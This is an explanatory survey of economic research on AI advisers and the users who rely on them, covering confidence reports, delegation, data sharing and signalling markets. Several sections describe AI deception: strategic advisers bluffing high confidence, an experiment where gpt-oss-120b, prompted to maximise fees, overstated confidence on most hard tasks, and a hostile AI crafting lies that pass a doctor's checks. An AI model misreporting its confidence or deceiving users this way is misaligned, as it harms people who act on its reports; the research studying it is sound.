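In the first round, a strategic adviser must also consider whether a failure would cost it the second fee. It wouldn't if the user expects every adviser to report honestly, because she would then attribute any failure after a high report to bad luck, since easy tasks also fail 15% of the time. Admitting that a task is hard would damage the adviser's reputation, because less able advisers face more hard tasks. In the example, a low report cuts her estimate of the chance that the adviser is able from 50% to 20%, and the trust index falls to 0.94. A high report raises the index to 4.25, whether or not the adviser then succeeds. A strategic adviser would therefore lose both fees if it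 reported a hard task honestly.

This result assumes that the players avoid any last-round equilibrium that is worse for both of them. Without that assumption, honest reporting is still possible in the first round, but only when the adviser's payoff is the same whatever it reports.

### When the adviser inflates its confidence

If the user delegates only when the adviser reports high confidence, a strategic adviser reports truthfully on easy tasks. How often it falsely reports high confidence on hard tasks depends on how a failure would affect its reputation.

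The misaligned adviser bluffs every time if she would still trust it after a failed bluff. In the example, this happens if she starts out 90% sure that the adviser is honest, because the trust index is still 2.06 after the failure. The more she trusts an adviser, the more readily she blames its failures on bad luck.

If she starts out only 50% sure, a failure lowers the index to 0.76 and costs the adviser the second fee. Suppose the adviser gives the current fee a weight of δ and the next one 1 − δ. A bluff fails 85% of the time, so the adviser bluffs on every hard task if δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), or above about 0.46.

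A more patient adviser can't always bluff in equilibrium, because a low report would then prove that the adviser was honest and guarantee it the second fee. It can't always be truthful either, because failures would again look like bad luck. In the example, it bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. At that rate, a low report is just enough evidence of honesty to make the user indifferent about whether to trust a high report in the next round.

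Making the adviser still more patient doesn't make it more honest. It bluffs 65% of the time whether δ is 0.05 or 0.45. But after a low report in the first round, she acts on a high report in the second 20% of the time when δ is 0.05 and 97% of the time when it is 0.45.

| Advisers' first-round reports | User's average payoff from the first task | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.500 | 0% |
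| Strategic advisers bluff about every hard task | 0.513 | 10% |
| Strategic advisers bluff about 65% of hard tasks | 0.552 | 42% |
| All advisers are honest | 0.625 | 100% |

Concern for the next fee thus helps her considerably, but it recovers less than half of what she would gain from honest reports.

### Why the adviser may hide its confidence

The user sees a result only when she delegates, so an adviser can avoid being tested by getting her to turn it down. This usually favors honesty, because reporting low confidence on a hard task keeps a failure off the adviser's record. A strategic adviser under-reports its confidence on easy tasks only if the user treats low confidence as a better sign than high confidence. Honest advisers report high confidence on every easy task, so treating low confidence this way can make sense only if most advisers are strategic.

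Arghal and colleagues construct a case in which a user thinks there is only a 15% chance that her adviser is honest rather than strategic. The adviser succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and she needs at least a 72.5% chance of success to delegate. A strategic adviser reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on 30% of hard ones. A high report therefore implies a 67% chance of success, so she doesn't delegate. A low report implies exactly 72.5%, which leaves her indifferent, and she delegates five times out of six.

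A strategic adviser with an easy task reports low confidence because a low report gets it hired. With a hard task, a low report would probably earn it the fee but also lead to a failure that ended the client's trust. If it reports high confidence instead, the client turns it down and never sees it fail, so its reputation survives.

This is an equilibrium, but it requires everyone to have settled on an inverted code. That seems unlikely when advisers report in ordinary language, where people already know what "confident" means.

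### A language model in the adviser's role

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, as the adviser. The prompt stated the payoffs, the user's beliefs about the adviser and the model's exact chance of success on the task, either 85% or 15%. The model therefore couldn't misreport its confidence simply because it didn't know its own ability. The researchers tested 25 combinations of beliefs and four values of δ, using 4,000 calls in total.

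The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones, which it knew it would probably fail. Its rate of bluffing about hard tasks varied with the situation:

| If the adviser fails after a high report | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user still trusts it | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% | 100% throughout |
| The user stops trusting it | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% | 57% on average, then 100% at δ = 0.65 |
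| (The user never delegates) | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% | No prediction |

In the second row, the model behaved much as the theory predicts until δ reached 0.65, where its bluffing rose less than predicted. In the first row, it bluffed less than predicted throughout, as though a failure could make the user stop trusting it.

The model's estimates help to explain this. The prompt asked it to estimate its payoff from each report. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance that she would at 68% on average. Where the second fee was safe, the model expected to get only 44% of that fee. Its choices were coherent given these estimates, since it sent the report with the higher stated payoff 95% of the time when the two payoffs differed. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more.

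In another test, the model had to judge its own chance of success. The researchers asked it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each both plainly and as a task in the game, in some cases several times.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Extra confidence when the answer was right | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
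| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The third row is better evidence of strategic reporting, because in the game the model's confidence was much less useful to a user for judging whether its answer was right.

### What the reports cost the user

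Arghal and colleagues then calculated what the reports from the main experiment would be worth to a user over two rounds. A naive user loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest adviser. A sophisticated user, who knows how strategic advisers report and how common honest and able advisers are, still loses about 48% of that gain, which is 71% of the naive user's loss.

In the worked example, understanding the adviser recovers little of the payoff lost to bluffing. If half of all advisers are honest and the rest always bluff, both users delegate after every high report, and each gets 0.513 from the first task. If only 30% are honest, the naive user still delegates and gets 0.468, while the sophisticated user does every task herself and gets 0.500, which is 0.032 more. She can't get the 0.625 that honest reports would have given her, because the reports don't distinguish easy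 tasks from hard ones well enough.

These losses are consistent with the result that an adviser can't hurt a user who understands it and is free to ignore it. That result compares her payoff with what she would get without an adviser, while the percentages compare it with what she would get from an honest one. A loss of 100% would leave her where she would be with no adviser, and a sophisticated user can't lose more than that.

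If every adviser is strategic, a naive user is better off without one unless at least 64% of them are able. If none are able, she gets about 0.54 from the two tasks, compared with 1.00 without an adviser. She loses 562% of the possible gain, a percentage that is so high partly because even honest advisers of low ability would add only 0.05 per task to her payoff.

A user who knows how strategic advisers report can still do worse on average than a naive user if she misjudges how many advisers are honest and able. This happens when every adviser is strategic and more than 73% are able, because she loses trust too easily and stops delegating to advisers that are worth the fee.

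### Two rounds and a stated incentive

The experiment measured only first-round reports. For the second round, which accounts for 66% of the naive user's loss, the calculation assumes that strategic advisers bluff about every hard task, as the theory predicts. The model bluffed less than predicted in the first round, so it might also do so in the second, which would make the loss smaller. The calculation also assumes that less able advisers report as the model did when the prompt described it as able. In a smaller test with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described it as less able.

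With only two rounds, a user has little chance to learn from experience. After a high report, an honest adviser fails 15% of the time. An adviser that always bluffs fails 29% of the time if it is able and 71% if it is less able. The user can't tell much from one result about which kind she has, but a hundred results would usually be enough. The user in the model also looks only one task ahead, so she never delegates in order to test the adviser. Someone who expected to use an adviser for years might well delegate for that reason, which would make it harder for the adviser to avoid being tested.

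More rounds don't guarantee honest advice, however. In one of Morris's examples, no informative equilibrium exists even though the number of rounds is unlimited and the honest adviser cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

The prompt told the model to maximise its fees, called it "strategic", and stated that a strategic adviser's report need not match the truth. Because the incentive came from the prompt, as in the cheap-talk experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, the results may not apply to a model trained to earn revenue.

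The numbers also depend on the prompt's wording. Across five versions, the average rate of bluffing ranged from 56% to 86%, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate. With the most manipulative version, a naive user would lose 85% of the possible gain instead of 68%. When the prompt asked only for a report, the model bluffed more as the current fee became more important, but hardly reacted to how honest the user thought it was. When the prompt also asked what the user would do, this pattern reversed.

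## What the user tells an adviser she does not fully trust

A user controls what she tells an adviser, though not how it reports its confidence. She decides how to describe what she wants, how to respond to its suggestions and which data to hand over. If she doesn't fully trust the adviser, complete honesty may not be her best policy.

### Asking for a funny email

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* describes a problem it calls delegated search. Only the AI knows which options are possible, but it relies on the user to declare her preferences, and those she declares may not be her true ones. The AI scores each option by the declared preferences, subtracts any penalty its developer has attached to that option, and returns the one with the highest score.

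In the example, the user wants an email, and her preferences are a weight on humour, y₁, and a weight on professionalism, y₂. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so declaring y₁ also fixes y₂. Her true y₁ is 0.79, which makes y₂ about 0.61. The developer has set penalties that steer the AI away from humour.

| Email | Humour | Professionalism | Penalty | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |
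| Funny | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Mediocre at both | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Professional yet funny | 1/2 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.01 |

Suppose only the first two emails are possible. If she declares her true weight of 0.79, the funny email scores 0.79 − 0.20 = 0.59 and the professional one scores 0.61, so she gets the professional one. If she declares 0.81, the funny email scores 0.61 and the professional one 0.59, so she gets the funny one, which she prefers. Any declared weight above 0.8 has the same effect.

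Now suppose all four are possible. If she declares 0.71, her favourite, the professional-yet-funny email, wins with a score of 0.709, just ahead of the professional one at 0.704. If she declares 0.79 or 0.81, the mediocre email wins with a score of about 0.68. A high declared weight on humour favours it because it has more humour than her favourite and a smaller penalty. The AI returns her favourite only if she declares between 0.70 and 0.74, so she has to understate how much she likes humour to get it.

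| Declared weight on humour | Her payoff if two emails are possible | Her payoff if all four are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 0.79 (the truth) | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A user who thinks that only the first two emails exist will declare more than 0.8. If she is wrong, she misses the best email. Immorlica and colleagues use this example to show that overstating can backfire. A slight overstatement can leave her worse off than declaring 0.71, but never worse off than telling the truth. A large one can be worse than the truth because, if she declares 0.90, she gets the purely funny email when the truth would have got her a better one.

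The truth is never the best of these declarations, because declaring either 0.71 or 0.81 does at least as well in both cases. Between the two, she should understate (0.71) if she thinks there is more than about a 71% chance that all four emails are possible, and overstate (0.81) otherwise.

She can avoid the gamble by asking for two drafts, one with each declaration, and keeping the better one. That works for emails, which are quick to produce and easy to judge, but less well for something like a business plan, where she may not be able to tell which draft is better.

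She could also cancel the penalties if she knew them and could declare any preferences. She would declare each email's true worth plus its penalty, the AI would subtract the penalty, and the scores would match her real preferences. She can't do this in the example because she declares only one number. A developer who wanted to rule out an email could also make its penalty infinite, and nothing she declared could offset it.

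### How far stated circumstances move real models

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) tested something like these penalties. Park wrote 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that served the company's immediate interests. In one, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue while monitoring it. Park asked each model for a recommendation 50 times, then asked again after adding that the company faced pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or strong competition.

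He counted how often this pressure reversed the majority recommendation in cases where the model had favored caution. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B reversed its recommendation in 20 of 30 cases before its developer trained it to follow instructions and behave safely, and in 5 of 57 afterwards. GPT-5 mini reversed in 15 of 60 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one of 60. GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases about the welfare of third parties, but in none about honesty or physical safety.

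The figures for Llama exaggerate how much flexibility the training removed. Even in the cases that Park counted, the model chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average before training, so a small influence, or chance, could reverse the majority. The prompts also described the company's circumstances without saying what the user wanted. A model might keep the same advice when a prompt describes a crisis but still help a user who says she has weighed the risk and decided to accept it.

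### When the user's behavior gives the wrong impression

The email user can declare whatever she likes, but some systems infer what people want from what they do, which isn't always good for them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user with two sides. Her rational side decides whether to engage with something, and her impulsive side determines how long she spends on it. The algorithm is designed to maximize the time she spends.

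One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges per call. A student may benefit from long conversations, but an engineer wants a quick answer. Suppose a quick answer is worth 1 to the engineer and a long conversation is worth 0.8. Suppose also that the chatbot offers long conversations by default because many of its users are like the student. If the engineer accepts them, she looks like a student to the chatbot and keeps getting them.

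She can reveal what she wants by refusing. She then gets nothing in that round, but the algorithm works out what kind of user she is and gives her quick answers from then on. Over N rounds, refusing once is worth N − 1 and always accepting is worth 0.8N, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five rounds ahead. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. If r_b is the value of what she really wants and r_a the value of what the algorithm prefers to offer, the burden is

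r_b / (r_b − r_a).

If the long conversation were worth 0.95, the burden would be 20 rounds. She would lose less in each round by giving in, but the losses would continue for as long as she used the chatbot. A user who plans far enough ahead takes a fixed loss once. Otherwise, she ends up serving the algorithm's goal, even though users in this model commit to their strategies first and the algorithm responds to them.

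A separate way to signal reduces the burden. Suppose a long conversation takes twice as long as a quick answer, and the chatbot adds a "not what I wanted" button that takes her 0.1 in effort to use. She can reveal her type by clicking, so she no longer has to turn down every long conversation. She still has to turn down slightly more than half of them, because otherwise the algorithm would earn more from her by continuing to offer them. Her first round is worth about 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 on average instead of 0, which cuts the burden from 5 rounds to 3.5. A button that took no effort would cut it to 3, so she benefits from having the button, not from the effort of using it.

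The burden also disappears if enough users share her preferences. The algorithm then does best by offering quick answers from the start, because too many people would refuse anything else. A provider could also remove the conflict by optimising for something other than engagement, but it would then have to estimate how much users benefit.

Shirali's results are purely theoretical and assume that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. They probably describe a video feed better than a chatbot. With a chatbot, the engineer can write "keep it short", which works like a button that takes no effort to press, as long as the chatbot gives her instructions more weight than its provider's interest in long conversations.

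### Giving data to an AI that may be hostile

How much harm an adviser can do can also depend on what the user tells it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a user who must decide which facts about her patients to give an AI without knowing whether it shares her goals completely or wants to hurt her.

Suppose the user is a doctor with 100 patients who might benefit from a risky treatment. She gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She knows from past records that 40% need the treatment, but not which ones. Without an AI she treats nobody and gets 0, since treating everybody would give her an average of −0.2 per patient.

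Forty of the patients have a certain marker on a scan, and the doctor doesn't know whether it has anything to do with needing treatment. She tells the AI who has the marker and asks how common the need is in each group. She then treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need it. Suppose that the patients with the marker are in fact exactly the ones who need treatment:

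| AI's report | Need among the 40 with the marker | Need among the 60 without it | Patients she treats | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 0 | The 40 with the marker | 0.4 |
| False | 0 | 40 | The 60 without it | −0.6 |

The false report passes every check she can make. It gives the right number of patients in each group, and it implies that 40 of the 100 need treatment, which matches her records. Only the link between the marker and the need for treatment is false. She has no data on that link, which is why she asked the AI.

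The doctor acts on the adviser's report as though it were true, so she isn't covered by the guarantee that an adviser can't hurt a user who understands it. She can protect herself only by choosing what to tell the adviser before it reports.

#### Trust, hedge and distrust

With 40% of patients in need, Fudenberg and Liang find three choices that can be optimal, depending on how likely the AI is to be hostile:

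| Choice | Share of patients the attribute picks out | Payoff if the AI is aligned | Payoff if it is hostile | Best if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

If the chance of hostility is 40%, for example, trust gives the doctor 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0 on average, the same as distrust. Hedging gives her 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04.

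Hedging works because a rare attribute limits which lies are believable. Suppose the marker picks out 19 of 100 patients. To get the other 81 treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them, or 41, need treatment. The doctor knows that only 40 patients need it, so she would catch the lie. The AI can therefore get only the 19 marked patients treated. If it is hostile and none of them need treatment, she loses 0.19.

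If the marker picks out 20 patients, the limit no longer protects her. The AI can now report that exactly half of the other 80 need treatment and get all 80 treated. At least 20 of those 80 do need it, because only 60 of the 100 patients don't, so her worst payoff drops from about −0.2 to −0.4. An attribute that picks out 30 patients gives her at most 0.3 and at worst −0.5. It is never her best choice, because trust is better on average if the chance of hostility is below 1/2, and hedging is better if that chance is above 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, sharing an intermediate amount of information is worse than sharing either less or more.

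When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the AI can't use the lie about the larger group, even at the trust point. If 25% need treatment and an attribute picks out 1% of patients, the AI can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1%. A doctor who will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients can reveal attributes that pick out 10% in total, in one group or several. Each extra patient the AI can influence improves the best case as much as it worsens the worst case, so she should trust the AI fully if it is more likely to be aligned than hostile, and otherwise tell it nothing.

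A hospital usually has records for several groups of patients, and the share who need treatment may be close to 50% in some groups and much higher or lower in others. As the hospital becomes more suspicious of the AI, it should hedge first in the more lopsided groups. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment. Hedging lets the AI single out up to 30% of patients in the first group but only 4% in the second, so hedging sacrifices much more of the AI's potential benefit in the second group. Once the chance that the AI is hostile passes one half, the hospital should stop relying on it, regardless of how lopsided the group is.

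#### Attributes with limited predictive power

So far the doctor has assumed that an attribute could be related to a patient's need in any way. Medical knowledge may let her rule out some of these relationships. For instance, she may know that a certain pattern of irregular heartbeats might prove that a patient needs treatment, but that no pattern could prove that a patient doesn't.

Fudenberg and Liang show that attributes of this kind are the best choice at intermediate levels of suspicion if no more than a third of patients need treatment. They help because even a patient whom a hostile AI selects for treatment has some chance of needing it. If 25% of patients need treatment, such attributes raise the chance of hostility at which the AI stops being worth using from one half to two thirds. But the gain is small. At a 50% chance of hostility, the doctor's expected payoff is about 0.018,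 compared with 0.25 if she could identify every patient in need.

### AIs that are neither friend nor foe

Most of the misaligned advisers in earlier sections wanted a sale, a fee or a good rating, and harm to the user was a side effect. The hostile AI in *Friend or Foe* has goals exactly opposite to the doctor's. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment as an open question.

A milder conflict of interest can do just as much damage. Suppose the AI earns a commission on every treatment. When 40 of the 100 patients have the marker, no report that fits the doctor's records can get more than 60 patients treated, so this AI always recommends treating the 60 without the marker. If the 40 with the marker are the ones who need treatment, the doctor gets −0.6, exactly as with a hostile AI. If need is unrelated to the marker, she gets only −0.12. If 40 of the 60 need treatment, the recommendation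 is right and she gets 0.2, whereas a hostile AI would have her treat the wrong patients. Assuming a hostile AI therefore gives the correct worst case for this kind of conflict but exaggerates how often it happens.

The best and worst cases also assume that the attribute can perfectly separate patients who need treatment from those who don't. Most medical attributes predict need much less accurately. If the attribute is unrelated to need, even an aligned AI can't improve on treating nobody.

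*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* analyses an AI whose bias is moderate but uncertain. It uses the same payoffs as the example of the user deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund, except that the AI makes the investment itself. The user can limit which actions it may take. For moderate biases, her best policy is a single cap of

1 − √(average of b²),

where b is the AI's bias. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.16. She should let the AI invest any share up to about 0.89, and her average loss is then 0.0105. That is nearly twice the 0.0057 she would lose if she knew the bias was 0.08, but far less than the 0.0833 she would lose without any advice. She can't do better by asking the AI how biased it is and setting the cap accordingly, because a more biased AI would claim whatever got it the looser cap.

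The best policy for a suspicious user therefore differs greatly between the two models. If the AI may be hostile, she should restrict what it knows or not use it at all. If its goals are close to hers, she should tell it everything and rule out only the most extreme actions. To choose between these policies, she needs some idea of the AI's likely goals, and her uncertainty about them may matter more than the exact probability of misalignment.

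### When to hand over the decision

People sensibly rely on doctors and financial advisers who don't want exactly what they want. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when an AI is aligned enough for a user to let it decide. They weigh how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, which is the range of options available to it.

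#### Accuracy against misalignment

Two of the examples involve a box containing an unknown sum of money, which may be negative. The user can open it and get the sum inside, or leave it closed and get 0. The agent she might delegate to learns one amount that is not in the box, so it knows more than she does.

In one example, the box holds −5, 3 or 8. The agent's payoff from opening it is the user's payoff plus 4 or minus 3, with equal probability, so the agent is sometimes too keen to open it and sometimes too reluctant. In the other, the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and the agent values amounts by their square roots. It treats a loss of 400 as −20 and a gain of 225 as 15, so it gives too little weight to the large loss.

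| Possible contents | User decides alone | Agent with her values decides | Misaligned agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100, 225 | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

These are the user's average payoffs before any fee. With the first box, the agent's misalignment slightly outweighs its extra knowledge, so she should decide for herself. With the second, she should delegate, even though the agent sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't want it to, because its knowledge raises her payoff by 29 while its misalignment lowers it by only about 6.

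Herrmann and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the user should delegate the second decision even if she has to pay the agent $50. She gains only about $23 by delegating, so a $50 fee would leave her about $27 worse off on average than if she left the box closed.

#### Wider options

An agent may also be worth using because it can do things the user can't. In another example, she faces one of three boxes at random. One is worth 2 on average if she opens it, and another is worth 0. She leaves the third closed because it would lose money, so she averages 0.67. The agent knows no more than she does and has the same values, but it has access to two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If it is equally likely to face any of the five, it averages 1.9.

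She should therefore be willing to pay the agent up to 1.23, even though wanting her money makes it misaligned to that extent. In an extreme case, she could gain by delegating to an agent that wanted to hurt her, if its worst option for her was still better than her own best one. But an agent with options she lacks can also be dangerous. An AI that can trade in markets its user can't enter may find better investments for her, or lose far more than she could have lost on her own.

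The user has to estimate all these quantities before she delegates. For small, frequent decisions, she can learn by trial and error whether the agent decides better than she does, but that is a poor way to judge whether to trust it with a single important decision.

#### Delegating everything

The conditions are much stricter if she wants to hand over every decision she might face. Even when the agent shares her values, she has to trust its estimates completely. For example, if she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least 10, she must also expect it to be at least 10. Herrmann and colleagues take this result from Dorst and colleagues.

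When the agent's values may also differ from hers, they prove that she should leave every possible decision to it only if she would rank the options as it does once she learns what it believes and wants. If she would still prefer a different option, some possible decision will depend on that disagreement, and she would do better to make that decision herself. A mild bias that hardly matters when an AI recommends televisions could therefore be a reason not to let it run a company.

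She may also do better by making a decision herself even when delegating it would be safe. In another of the paper's examples, a user thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Her AI always forecasts either 60% or 40%, but she knows it is underconfident: it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% forecast. She can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Letting the AI decide is safe because, whatever the ticket's price, she does at least as well as she would by deciding without its forecast.

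But she does better still if she hears the forecast and decides for herself. At a price of 0.90, the AI never buys because its probability of rain is never high enough, so she gets 0. If she decides, she buys whenever it forecasts 60% and gains 0.05 on average. At a price of 0.30, the AI always buys and she averages 0.20. She would average 0.35 if she bought only after a forecast of 60%.

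## Games between several users who consult advisers

An adviser can hurt a user who is free to ignore it if other people react to her having it and their actions affect her payoff. Better alignment doesn't always prevent this, because even an AI that does exactly what she asks can leave her worse off. She can also benefit from an AI that rules out something she would like to do.

### The recommendation letter

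*Generative AI as Economic Agents* gives an example of the first kind. A professor writes a recommendation letter for a student, who is equally likely to be strong or typical. The professor knows which, but the employer doesn't. The effort of writing a strong letter reduces the professor's payoff by 4, while writing a weak one doesn't reduce it. The professor gets 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one.

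If the professor wrote strong letters only for strong students, the employer would hire everyone who had one. The professor would then gain 6 − 4 = 2 by writing one for a typical student too. But if every student had a strong letter, the employer would lose 0.5 on average by hiring and would stop. In the equilibrium where letters matter, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and half of the typical ones. Two thirds of strong letters are then for strong students, so the employer expects 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 from hiring and is indifferent about it. It hires with probability p = 2/3, since the professor is indifferent about writing a strong letter for a typical student when 6p = 4.

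Now suppose that, with an AI's help, writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 1 instead of 4. The employer is still indifferent only if half of the typical students get strong letters, so that share doesn't change. But the professor is now indifferent only if 6p = 1, so p falls to 1/6.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a strong letter | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that a strong letter leads to a hire | 2/3 | 1/6 |
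| Chance that a typical student gets the job | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Professor's average payoff | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Employer's average payoff | 0 | 0 |

Each strong letter takes the professor 3 units less effort to write, yet the professor still ends up with a quarter of the original payoff. Strong students, who always get a strong letter, do worst of all. These losses don't require misalignment, because the AI here has no aims of its own and only makes writing easier. The professor could decline to use it, but the employer couldn't tell, and so would trust a letter written without it no more than any other. Immorlica and colleagues attribute the loss to the professor's inability to commit to not using the AI.

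Each professor is nonetheless tempted to use the AI. If employers still expected strong letters to cost 4, a professor who secretly had the AI would write one for every student and get an average payoff of 4.33. The gain disappears once employers know that professors have the AI.

The loss arises entirely because the AI lowers the cost of letters for typical students. Suppose the AI could write a convincing letter only when it had real achievements to describe, so the cost fell to 1 for strong students and stayed at 4 for typical ones. A strong letter would still lead to a hire two thirds of the time, and the professor's payoff would rise to about 2.83.

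### Evidence from job applications

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where workers compete for short jobs by submitting an asking wage and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the job post. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

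Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on 5.8 million bids to study a tool that the same site launched in April 2023, which writes a tailored letter at one click. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting the worker) fell by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who didn't use the tool resemble the professor who declines to use the AI. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and they gave less weight to everybody's letters. But some workers who avoided the tool may have used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

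The tool helped weak writers most, as one would expect if it made imitation easier. Workers with access to it may also have gained individually, since their chance of a callback rose by 5.2%, but Cui and colleagues don't consider that estimate robust.

The professor's example predicts a collapse in hiring, but Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or job completion. This is probably because employers had other information, whereas the employer in the example has only the letter. After the launch, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score on the site became 22% stronger. Relying on reputation may be harder on newcomers, who don't have one yet.

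Galdin and Silbert used data from before language models to simulate a market in which written proposals conveyed no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and workers' total surplus by 4%, while employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for worse hires. The losses fell mainly on the people sending the signals, as in the letter example. But the simulation assumes a greater loss of information than the evidence shows, because tailoring still predicted callbacks after the site launched its tool.

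*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which a writing tool that didn't generate text had a better effect, increasing hiring by making résumés clearer. A tool can make true information easier to read without making false impressions easier to create.

#### When employers still learn who is able

AI can also hurt applicants without making their applications less informative. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026) models applicants who buy AI help to show their ability. For example, suppose passing as strong is worth 6 to any applicant, and each unit of quality in an application costs strong applicants 1 and weak ones 2. Strong applicants must then produce 3 units to make imitation pointless for weak ones. If an AI lowers the cost per unit, including its own price, to 0.9 for strong applicants and 1 for weak ones, strong applicants must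 produce 6 units to stand out. They then spend 5.4 instead of 3, and the employer learns the same thing as before.

If the provider then improved the tool for weak applicants, so that a unit cost them 0.95, strong applicants would need about 6.3 units and buy more AI help to produce them. Vaccari shows that a provider can profit from such an improvement even when it lowers total welfare.

### A visible AI that only cooperates

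The professor's problem is that nobody can see a decision not to use AI. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) studies what happens if people can see which AI someone uses. The AI in the paper acts for its user as well as advising her, and a "moral AI" can only cooperate. It is misaligned with her in a limited sense, because in some situations she would prefer it not to cooperate.

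In the model, people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. In one numerical version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Some people are selfish and care only about these material payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3, so they want to cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can see another person's type.

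Suppose 30% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, if all the conditional cooperators cooperated, each would get 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on average, but could get 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 by defecting. So they defect, and everyone gets 1. Cooperation is possible only if conditional cooperators make up at least half of the population.

Each person can now choose between the moral AI and an unconstrained one, and sees the other's choice before acting. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows that this opponent will cooperate, so she cooperates too. A selfish person defects. Choosing the moral AI therefore raises the user's payoff from 1 to 6 when the opponent is a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, because mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection. Against a selfish opponent, it lowers the user's payoff from 1 to 0.

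If nobody else has the moral AI, choosing it is worthwhile when 5 times the share of conditional cooperators exceeds the share of selfish people, that is, when more than 1/6 of people are conditional cooperators. The benefit shrinks as more conditional cooperators adopt it, because they would have cooperated with its other users even without it. With 30% conditional cooperators, adoption stops when 16% of the population has the moral AI and 14% are conditional cooperators without it. The expected benefit, 0.14 × 5, then equals the expected loss, 0.7 × 1.

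| | Average payoff, counting the value placed on cooperation | Average material payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if there is no AI | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperator with the moral AI | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 1.80 | 1.32 |
| Selfish person | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Everybody gains by their own standards. Mutual cooperation still happens in only about 7% of meetings, but it wouldn't happen at all without AI. Selfish people don't want the moral AI because they do better by exploiting those who have it.

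#### Why demand disappears

In the last column of the table, conditional cooperators earn about 1.10 on average and selfish people earn 1.64. Ao and Wu assume, as is standard in evolutionary models of preferences, that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore declines, and so does demand for the moral AI. When conditional cooperators make up 20% of the population, only 4% of people use the moral AI, and when they make up 1/6, nobody does.

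Everyone then defects again, as they would have without AI, but conditional cooperators now make up 17% of the population. Without the moral AI, their share would have stayed at 30%, because both types would have earned 1.

Weaker commitment can make this process stop earlier or go further. If people could see an opponent's choice of AI only 80% of the time, adoption would stop with the share of conditional cooperators at 21%, higher than under full commitment. If everybody could see the choice but the restriction failed 10% of the time, the share would fall further, to about 15.5%, because the occasional chance to defect makes the moral AI slightly more attractive to its users.

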